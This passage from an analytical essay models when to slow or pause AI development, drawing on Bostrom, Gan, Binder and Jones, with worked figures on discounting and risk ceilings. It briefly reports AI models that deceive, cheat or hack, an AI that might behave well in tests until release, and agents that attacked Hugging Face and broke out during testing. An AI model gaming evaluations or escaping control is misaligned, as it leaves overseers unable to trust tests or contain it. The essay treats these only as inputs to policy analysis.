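All these calculations assume a single planner who acts for everyone, so no competitor can continue when the planner stops. One participant in the 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noted that fear of falling behind an enemy can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. That would weaken the link between wealth and safety.

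The planner also never makes mistakes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. In Jones's model, misjudging the risk is enough to do harm. Suppose the planner believes the yearly risk is 1 percent when it is 2 percent. At a curvature of 2, the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and exposes humanity to a total risk of 8.6 percent, when the best choice was not to start. The loss is equivalent to 3.1 percent of today's welfare. The opposite mistake, never starting because the risk seems to be 2 percent when it is 1, leads to a loss of 1.4 percent. At a curvature of 1, the losses are 25 and 12 percent. In this example, underestimating the risk therefore does about twice as much harm as overestimating it.

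At a curvature of 2, a planner who thought both values equally likely and could learn nothing more would run the AI for only about 11 months. If research could show which value is correct, waiting for the result might be even better, as in the analysis of option value.

The productivity of safety research is just as uncertain. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator who must set rules before learning how productive that research is. In one scenario, the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1 percent or less and to delay AI by no more than a year. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's main estimate, which comes from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Otherwise, the regulator must accept either more risk or a longer delay. Gan includes a rival only indirectly,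 as the reason for the one-year limit.

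## How the answer depends on whose lives and which years count

The planners in these growth models also have to decide whose welfare to count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who could ever live and concluded that even a small cut in the risk of extinction would justify a delay of millions of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only people now alive and concluded that they could gain from an early launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), even if it might well kill them all.

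### Counting everyone who could ever live

The first argument begins with what is lost through delay, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. Bostrom imagined a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If each star supported 10^10 people, every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 possible lives. If the civilisation ran simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

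Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of that future, about the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of risk that nobody ever gets there. He therefore judged that cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so someone who wants the largest total of worthwhile lives should give speed almost no weight compared with safety.

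On this view, a five-year restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a millionth of a percentage point. The threshold was 12.7 points in the earlier example, where a doubling of welfare was postponed by five years at a 3 percent discount rate. But if the restriction raised the risk of extinction or permanent stagnation by the same tiny amount, for instance by prolonging the danger from pandemics and wars, someone who holds this view should oppose it. The present cost of a restriction is therefore nearly irrelevant on this view, but it doesn't follow that restriction makes people safer.

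It also assumes that value keeps adding up as more people live, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place.

### Whether later people may count for less

Suppose a delay raises the chance of reaching this long future from 90 to 91 percent, and nearly all the value comes after the delay. Without discounting, the improvement justifies a delay of up to about 11 million years. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the limit falls to 11 years. At 1.5 percent it is about nine months, and at 3 percent it is less than five months.

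Economists discount for two separate reasons, which they usually combine in a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and η is the curvature of utility. Their product accounts for the fact that later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will help them less. δ gives people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

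This disagreement mattered in practice in climate economics. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1 percent, to allow only for the chance of human extinction, for a total discount rate of about 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus objected that people demand much higher returns on their investments. He set δ at 1.5 percent, for a total of about 5.5 percent. At Stern's rate, damage a century from now counts about a quarter as much as the same damage today, compared with 0.4 percent as much at Nordhaus's. This difference largely explains why Stern wanted steep emissions cuts at once while Nordhaus wanted to tighten policy gradually.

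The relevant term for extinction is δ, because future people's wealth is a reason to give them less money but not to care less whether they live. Market returns reflect how people trade off their own money over time, so they are weak evidence about how much someone born in 2200 matters. The better argument for some discounting is that without it, the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything for the far larger number of people who could come later.

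### Counting only people now alive

Others reject adding up the welfare of all possible people. They hold a person-affecting view, which counts only how well life goes for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On this view, extinction harms the people it kills but not those who are never born because of it.

The best-known objection to person-affecting views is Parfit's non-identity problem. Almost any large policy affects who has children with whom, and when. If a policy makes life much worse in 2200, the people living then can't say it harmed them, because without it they would never have existed. A person-affecting view therefore seems to permit creating someone with a barely good life instead of someone else with a wonderful one. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Elliott reports that a growing number of philosophers accept this verdict and that others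 have built versions of the view that avoid it. He argues that the problem still leaves such views with a dilemma.

Bostrom doesn't fully endorse the view either. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he described it as a possible part of a more complex and plausible view. In 2003 he had noted that people who hold the simpler view would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, a trade-off he works out in the 2026 paper.

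Its first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

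(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If success also made each year of life twice as good, the limits in these two cases would rise to about 98.6 and 67 percent.

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

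The 97 percent limit depends mainly on the assumed cure for ageing, but also on the assumption that death is the worst outcome, which readers of the paper objected to. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as success would be good, the limit would fall to about 49 percent. In the other direction, Bostrom points out that x is the chance of extinction, and that an AI with the wrong aims might not kill everyone.

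### How long to wait for safety research

In a second model, people can postpone the launch while safety research lowers the risk. Until the launch, each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year.

Suppose launching now carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. Waiting also means a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, but this matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so it offsets only about 1.25 points of the gain. People therefore do better to wait. As the risk shrinks, each further year removes less of it, and after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent, waiting longer is no longer worthwhile.

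In general, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and s is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 for a tenth a year). If the risk starts at p₀, above this level, the best delay is ln(p₀/p*)/s.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay from 20 percent | Delay from 50 percent | Delay from 80 percent |
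|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 percent | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

*Best delay in Bostrom's model without discounting, by initial risk of catastrophe. Illustrative figures.*

Most of the delays are below ten years because the yearly loss from waiting stays about the same while the gain from safety research shrinks. An early launch is favoured when research is very fast, because most of the work is finished within a year or two, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves too little. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its level each year, a year's wait removes half a percentage point of risk, but the loss from waiting is equivalent to 1.25 points. The model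 therefore recommends launching at once, with an even chance of killing everyone. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent of its level each year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years, although the paper's table shows 14.3, apparently a misprint that a reader noticed.

If future people count, slow safety research is a reason to wait much longer, because removing half a percentage point of extinction risk would be worth millions of years of delay. Someone who counts only people alive today could agree that the research is going badly and conclude that waiting is pointless.

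In the model, Bostrom assumes that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research is equally productive throughout. He relaxes both assumptions in a later version with several phases of development.

### Impatience about one's own life

Discounting here expresses how much people prefer their own earlier years to their later ones, which is easier to defend than making other people's lives count for less.

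If future years are discounted at 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years has a present value of about 33 years, and one of 40 years has a present value of about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as life without AI, instead of 35 times as much. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. People have less reason to hurry because they place little value on the distant centuries they could gain, but they would still lose the next few decades if a failed launch killed them.

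If a successful launch also makes life much better, impatience can have the opposite effect, because each year of delay postpones the better life.

| Discount rate | Life equally good after launch | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 percent | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| 3 percent | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 percent | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

*Best delay in years, from Bostrom's formulas, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Illustrative figures.*

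Doubling the quality of life after the launch doesn't always reverse the effect. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent still lengthens the best delay from 22 to 31 years.

People may also care less about each additional year the longer they expect to live. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom allows for this with a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. In the example with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, this adjustment lengthens the delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The change is modest, but we can't learn much from those studies about how people would value a thousand extra years.

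### Old and young

An average life expectancy hides a conflict between age groups. In the example where the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone who expects to live another 10 years would want to launch after about four months, if they don't discount. Someone who expects to live another 60 would want to wait almost 13 years.

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have reason to prefer an earlier launch. Jones similarly found that poorer people have more reason to gamble on growth. If policymakers give extra weight to the worst off, as some moral theories recommend, the best delay becomes even shorter.

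One could reply with what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This would favour the young, who still have most of their normal lifespan to lose, and would make the best delay significantly longer. Bostrom thinks the view appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 70 value their lives, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

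Grandparents who care about their grandchildren may want a later launch than would be best for themselves alone. But young people also care about their parents, who have less time left, and so may want an earlier launch. Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

The harm from a delay also depends on people's ages. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are far from old age. The rate among people now alive will rise as they get older. If it averages 1 percent a year during the delay, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is more than eight years instead of eight months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay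 is about 17 years instead of nine. Even someone who cares only about people now alive may therefore have reason to accept a much longer delay than Bostrom's constant death rate implies.

Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting even less harmful. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could justify postponing the launch for decades. A restriction that exempted specialised medical AI, as Aguirre proposes, would still allow that AI to help develop such a treatment.

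### A bargain most people would refuse

A reader of the paper tested the 97 percent figure by imagining that superintelligence would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40, so the simple model implies that people should accept this bargain. Most would find it monstrous. Yet it is arguably better than a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, because the survivors could have descendants. On this argument, anyone who refuses the bargain and cares even slightly about future generations should also refuse a 97 percent risk of everyone dying.

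Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. It leaves out how unequally people would fare and how the value of extra years declines. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good or bad.

The first part of this reply is right about the model, so nobody should cite the 97 percent as a tolerable level of danger. The second part is less convincing, because a company that knowingly launched a system with a high chance of killing everyone would be imposing that risk on people who had not agreed to it, not just allowing progress to continue.

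Consent is also a main concern in *Full speed ahead!* by the mathematician Haggstrom, who wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in return for living to 1,000. The model couldn't account for such a refusal, because it measures how long and how well people live, not what they want. Bostrom answered a similar criticism by saying that patients can make their own decisions about surgery and still find an analysis of the odds useful.

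Many people care about what happens after their own deaths, and this changes the result. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recalculated the model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent. In the recalculation, every immediate launch in Bostrom's table became a wait of at least four years. Near the best date for the living, a long further delay therefore shortens their lives relatively little on average and protects future people a great deal. Those who die during the 11 years lose much more than the average.

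It is uncertain whether people would agree to this. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on current citizens than on protecting distant generations. A critic replied that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

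## Whether to slow down early or pause later

Bostrom's formulas for the best launch date assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. If it goes faster at some stages, the timing of a delay may matter as much as its length.

### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Damon Binder proposed a simple rule in 2021, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises. Suppose people can launch a superintelligent system whenever they like. A safe launch secures humanity's future, and an unsafe one ends it. Until the launch, something else, such as a nuclear war, may destroy humanity at a rate of m per year. If p is the chance that a launch in year t would succeed, the chance of surviving both dangers is

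e^(−mt) × p

This increases with time as long as

p′/p > m

where p′ is the yearly rise in p. People should therefore wait as long as safety research raises the chance of success by a larger proportion each year than the background risk takes away.

For example, suppose the risk from AI is 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting another year then adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. If the background risk is also 0.1 percent a year, it offsets that gain, and it is time to launch. In general, if the background risk has a continuous rate m and AI risk falls at a continuous rate s, the best time to launch is when AI risk reaches m/(m + s).

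Bostrom's threshold for people now alive comes from almost the same formula, but with each person's own 2.5 percent yearly risk of dying in place of humanity's 0.1 percent. This raises the acceptable AI risk from about 1 percent to about 19 percent. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly risk of its country's destruction would accept an AI risk of about 9 percent. So anyone who fears for their own survival more than for humanity's has a reason to launch AI too early.

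The rule never justifies waiting forever, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. It is also based only on what the next stretch of waiting would achieve, so if safety research is slow now but will speed up later, people who follow the rule step by step could launch just before waiting became most useful.

### What a delay does without safety research

Binder's rule treats the launch as the only moment of danger from AI. Gan spreads the danger over the whole period of development. At any time, the hazard rate is

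[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and Ḟ is how fast that capability rises. The state risk, h, comes from having that model in use, and the step risk, k, comes from each advance. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by 0.69 halves both risks.

If safety research achieves nothing, S stays at zero and the total danger of getting from one level of capability to another is

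∫ h(F)/Ḟ dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Halving the speed doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so in this case slowing down adds danger and removes none.

Gan's numerical scenario begins with an AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of losing control. If a rule cut capability research from 50 percent of compute to 7.7 percent, development would take a year longer. Under that rule, the risk would rise to about 80 percent if safety research were useless.

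A full pause can have a different effect if the supply of chips keeps growing. In the scenario, a year's pause at the beginning lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learns anything, because the early models are fairly harmless and developers later use the extra chips to get through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that each step is equally dangerous at any speed, and it would weaken or reverse if having extra chips made developers careless.

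### The argument for waiting until there is something to study

Amodei thinks the main question about any slowdown is what people would do with the extra time. He argues that they would have had little to do in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying such misbehavior in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can investigate the causes and how to prevent them.

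This explains why a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, but it doesn't show that now is the best time. The next model will usually be more informative than the present one, so someone could always use the argument to delay a slowdown another year. By 2029, the models of 2026 may also seem too primitive to learn much from. Amodei's case for acting now therefore also depends on his forecast that similar but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

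The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls the best time to slow down a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which AI is close enough to a danger for safety work to be most useful, but not yet very dangerous. Suppose developers would pass through this window in six months. A year-long pause before the window would still leave researchers only six months inside it, or less if an overhang speeds developers up. Halving developers' speed inside the window would give researchers 12 months, and a year's pause inside it would give them 18.

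Nobody knows exactly where such a window begins, and people may not recognise it while they are in it. felipecalerof therefore prefers a slowdown that starts before the window, lasts throughout it and becomes stricter or looser as evidence comes in. If capabilities stay at one level for too long, researchers run out of useful things to learn from the same models, and thieves have more time to steal them. It may then be better to let capabilities rise a little and slow down again.

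The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most useful late in development, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research themselves. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still relatively weak. But it accepts that there is a reason to stay longer at lower capability levels if companies cannot stop rivals from stealing or copying their models, because rivals would gain less from weaker models.

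### Hurrying first and pausing afterwards

Bostrom develops the case for a late pause by dividing the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will also work on AGI. In the second, AGI exists but its developers hold it back from general use. Researchers can then study it directly under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

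*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls the resulting burst of safety progress a "safety windfall". Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and still fast for about another year. It then slows to its earlier pace for several years as the easier problems run out, and finally becomes very slow. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after AGI exists lasts a few months or years.

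If people can also shorten the first phase, before AGI exists, doing so is often best. Suppose the risk of a launch is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent of its level each year until AGI exists, by half in the first year afterwards, and then by 5 percent a year again. AGI would normally arrive in five years, but developers could have it immediately if they hurried.

| Plan | Risk at launch | Average remaining life | Chance that humanity survives |
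|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in year 5, launch at once | 39 percent | 762 years | 61 percent |
| AGI in year 5, then a year's pause | 19 percent | 977 years | 80 percent |
| AGI now, then a year's pause | 25 percent | 1,025 years | 75 percent |

*Illustrative arithmetic using the simplest version of Bostrom's model, without discounting. The last column assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year.*

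Both plans with a pause are far better than launching immediately. Whether to hurry before the pause depends on whose lives count. Hurrying adds about 48 years to the average life expectancy of people now alive, because fewer of them die while waiting for AGI, but it also lowers humanity's chance of survival by about five percentage points. Someone who follows Binder's rule should therefore not hurry, and should keep waiting after the year-long pause until the risk falls below 2 percent, which would take another 45 years.

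The model also assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, so an AGI that its developers are still studying is harmless. This omits a danger that matters a great deal for a late pause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested when they broke out. If keeping an unreleased AGI carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, a year's pause would still be worthwhile in the example, because halving a 50 percent risk would far outweigh the risk added by the pause. A second year would not be worthwhile, because it would remove only about one percentage point of launch risk and add about 11 points from the system itself.

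Bostrom notes that the world outside the laboratory may become more dangerous around this time. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. If the death rate doubled when AGI became possible, the best pause in his scenarios would be somewhat shorter. He also points out that an early pause could make a later one less likely, because people may decide that the first was pointless.

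### Letting tests decide

A planned pause of fixed length will be too long for some systems and too short for others. Bostrom therefore also models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous a new AGI is. The initial risk of catastrophe is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with each value equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer tests the system, which fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

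The average risk is 50 percent at the start and 40 percent by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best plan is to launch early after a series of passes and keep working after failures. The wait is typically no more than a year or two, unless the system started out very dangerous.

These tests can identify a very dangerous system but cannot confirm that a system is safe. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten, so even ten passes in a row would be only about three times as likely from the safer system. The calculation also assumes that systems behave the same way in tests as they do after release. An AI that recognised a test and behaved well until its release would pass more often than these rates. As Bostrom notes,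 testing is useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans because of the results.

### The argument for learning early

Safety research done early can protect every model that comes later, while research done late protects only the models still to come. Gan calculates what a month's pause is worth at different dates, if developers afterwards continue exactly as they would have done. The pause lowers cumulative hazard by

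mA − w

where m is the rate at which research reduces later danger, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state risk of the model already in use. At the start of the scenario m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month saves about 0.117. The value then falls, because there is less danger left to prevent and the model in use becomes more dangerous. It reaches zero around month 16 of 18.

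This seems to contradict the argument for a late pause, but the calculation assumes that research is equally productive throughout and that all its results remain useful. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which developers move all their compute from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still protects the final model | Best start for the pause | Total risk if it starts at once | Total risk with the best start |
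|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | at once | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| three times higher | all | at once | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| unchanged | half | month 2.1 | 31 percent | 31 percent |
| three times higher | half | month 9.2 | 30 percent | 27 percent |

*Results from Gan's scenario, in which the risk without a pause is 75 percent. The figures illustrate the assumptions and do not measure the danger of AI.*

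Waiting helps noticeably only if both later research is more productive and early knowledge becomes outdated. Even then, it lowers total risk by only about three percentage points. Starting immediately is therefore a fairly safe choice across these four cases.

Bostrom's safety windfall could be much larger than a threefold rise. In the example with the hurried AGI, research becomes more than 13 times as productive. Even this might not justify waiting in Gan's scenario, because risk accumulates before the final system exists. At full speed, the cumulative chance of catastrophe is already about 15 percent by month 12, so a pause that began then would do no better than the early pause in the first row of the table, even if it made AI perfectly safe from then on.

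The disagreement between Bostrom and Gan depends largely on when the danger begins. If almost all of it comes from launching a finished system, people lose little safety by waiting until that system exists to study it. But if weaker systems can already escape human control, people will face some of the danger before the best research becomes possible.

### Keeping both a risk limit and a deadline

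In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out what it takes for the regulator to keep its promises to cap the monthly risk and limit the delay to a year.

The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just having the final model in use would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, equivalent to a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The rate can exceed 1 because it isn't a probability.

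The final model therefore exceeds the ceiling by a factor of 57, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. According to Gan's main estimate, each halving would take 2.9 months if developers used all their compute for this research, so they need at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and can be delayed by up to 12.

Keeping both promises requires productivity of at least 57 percent of the main estimate (17.2 ÷ 30), however the research is ordered and the pauses are arranged.

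Even at 57 percent, it may still be impossible to fulfill both promises, because developers also need compute to build the more capable models. Gan proposes that developers spend a year putting all their compute into safety research without advancing capabilities, then follow the original path of development exactly a year late.

In the second stage, capability research needs a smaller share of compute because the total supply keeps growing. In the scenario, supply doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Capability research that would have taken half of all compute at the start takes an eighth a year later. Developers can advance at the original speed and use the remaining seven eighths for safety research.

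This plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the main estimate. It needs more than the theoretical minimum of 57 percent mainly because the ceiling must also cover the step risk of building the final model. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 57 and 69 percent.

At 69 percent, learning first and then replaying leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all the value AI services would have given them in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. The five-year loss looks small because services grow so fast that most of their value comes after the plan has ended.

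If the regulator were sure that safety research was at least as productive as the main estimate, a plan requiring much less sacrifice would be enough. Developers would do only safety research for 7.5 months, then devote about 21 percent of their compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety research and 39 percent to customers.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it works | Time spent on safety research alone | Value lost over two years | Value lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
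|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69 percent of the main estimate | 12 months | 100 percent | 13 percent | 8 percent |
| Cheaper | the main estimate | 7.5 months | about half | 4.1 percent | 8 percent |

*Two plans in Gan's scenario that keep the ceiling and the one-year deadline. The risk is for the lowest productivity at which each plan works.*

If productivity matched the main estimate, the cautious plan would leave a risk of only 2 percent. The plan gives up extra value to protect against research being less productive than expected. Better evidence about productivity would let the regulator be less cautious, and the difference of almost nine percentage points in five-year value suggests how useful such evidence could be.

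These losses include only the value of AI services to customers. They leave out people who die because a cure comes a year late, and the value of services that people would lose in a catastrophe. So they cannot show on their own whether the plan is worthwhile.

A monthly ceiling also permits a high total risk. If the monthly risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plans have a much lower total risk because the monthly risk reaches the ceiling only at the end. A regulator who cares about total risk should limit it as well as the monthly rate.

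The promises are much harder to keep with a late pause. Even in the case most favourable to waiting, where research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, no year-long pause works at the ceiling of 0.0492, whenever it begins, if developers return to their usual safety effort afterwards. With a ceiling about three times as high, only pauses that begin between months 13.5 and 15.8 work. Earlier ones produce too little lasting knowledge, and later ones begin after the danger has passed the ceiling. A regulator would have to start the pause within this window of just over two months without knowing exactly when it fell.

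### How productive safety research is

Gan's numbers start from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk, the three companies and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up. The group also guessed that a system of outside risk assessment could reduce the risk to around 40 percent. It offered its figures on risk and the length of development "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both.

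Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the two risk figures by assuming that a year's pause at the start produced the whole improvement. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. For the hazard to fall that much, each month of research must remove about 8.3 percent of all later danger. The 57 and 69 percent limits depend mainly on this estimate, which is based on two guesses and an assumption about how they are connected, with no experimental evidence.

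A modest change in the guesses can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the year's pause reduced the risk from 75 to 60 percent, rather than to 40 percent. Research would then remove only about 3.6 percent of later danger a month. With the same ceiling, Gan's calculation would give a minimum of about 31.5 months of safety research, more than the 30 available. A regulator who believed this less optimistic estimate would have to loosen the ceiling or extend the deadline.

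Other changes matter less. If the risk at full speed were 25, 10 or 5 percent and the ceiling were proportionally lower, the limits would still be 57 and 69 percent. If development took 36 months at full speed, the limits would fall to 50 and 59 percent, but the cautious plan would remove 43 percent of five-year customer value. The assumption that knowledge lasts matters more. If half of it became outdated by the end, learning first and then replaying would work only if research were 7 percent more productive than estimated in that version of the scenario.

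Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of losing control. Researchers can show that a method makes a model cheat less often in a test, but they don't know how much this reduces the danger from a far more capable successor. Gan argues that a regulator needs to know both the size of the reduction and how much of it carries over to more capable models. Amodei is optimistic about the extra time but gives no number for either.

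A ceiling can even backfire if safety research is very unproductive. In Gan's scenario, developers comply with the ceiling by slowing down as much as necessary and moving the freed compute to safety research. When that research is only a quarter as productive as the main estimate, they need 52 months of delay. In a version that keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent, the ceiling raises total risk by 20 percentage points, because people live for years with models only slightly below the limit.

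Safety research may also make AI more capable, since much of the work serves both purposes. Gan tests a case in which a fifth of safety compute also improves capabilities. A year's pause devoted to safety then lowers the risk by 49 points instead of 55.

Early research doesn't always require an early slowdown, since the compute can be diverted from serving customers. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the risk by 29 points. It would also provide evidence about productivity before the regulator had to choose a ceiling.

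Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly recommend in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if it proves necessary. This fits Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful late. On Gan's assumptions, however, governments would miss the months when a pause is most useful, unless companies expand their safety research in the meantime.

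## Why people and governments abandon sacrifices with delayed rewards

A government that plans to restrict AI later, or to keep a limit in place for several years, may change its mind when it has to make the sacrifice, even if it has learned nothing new about the danger. Impatience is one reason, but patient governments also make promises that they later have good reason to break. When a group has to make the sacrifice together, each member also has to trust the others to do their part.

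### Present bias

Present bias is the extra weight people give to the immediate present over every later date. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would choose the seven hours. But when April 1 comes, most people are inclined to put the work off.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes such preferences with two numbers. If u₀ is welfare now and u₁, u₂ and so on are welfare in later years, a person today tries to maximise

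u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary yearly discount factor, about 0.97 at a discount rate of 3 percent. The factor β represents present bias by lowering the weight of everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, only ordinary discounting remains.

Suppose a restriction would start next year, cost 6 in that year and bring a benefit of 10 ten years later. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 0.97. Today, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so β reduces both. The cost counts as 0.7 × 0.97 × 6, or 4.1, and the benefit as 0.7 × 0.97^11 × 10, or 5.0, so the government plans to go ahead. A year later, the cost is immediate and counts as the full 6, while the benefit counts as only 0.7 × 0.97^10 × 10, or 5.2, so the government drops the restriction.

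Ordinary discounting can't cause this reversal. With β at 1, the benefit is worth 7.4 when the year comes, against a cost of 6. A year earlier both numbers are 3 percent smaller, so the government favours the restriction at both dates. With a discount factor of 0.94, the benefit is worth only 5.4 and the government rejects the restriction at both dates. Such a government may care too little about the future, but it is consistent and wouldn't want to restrict its own later choices, whereas a present-biased government might.

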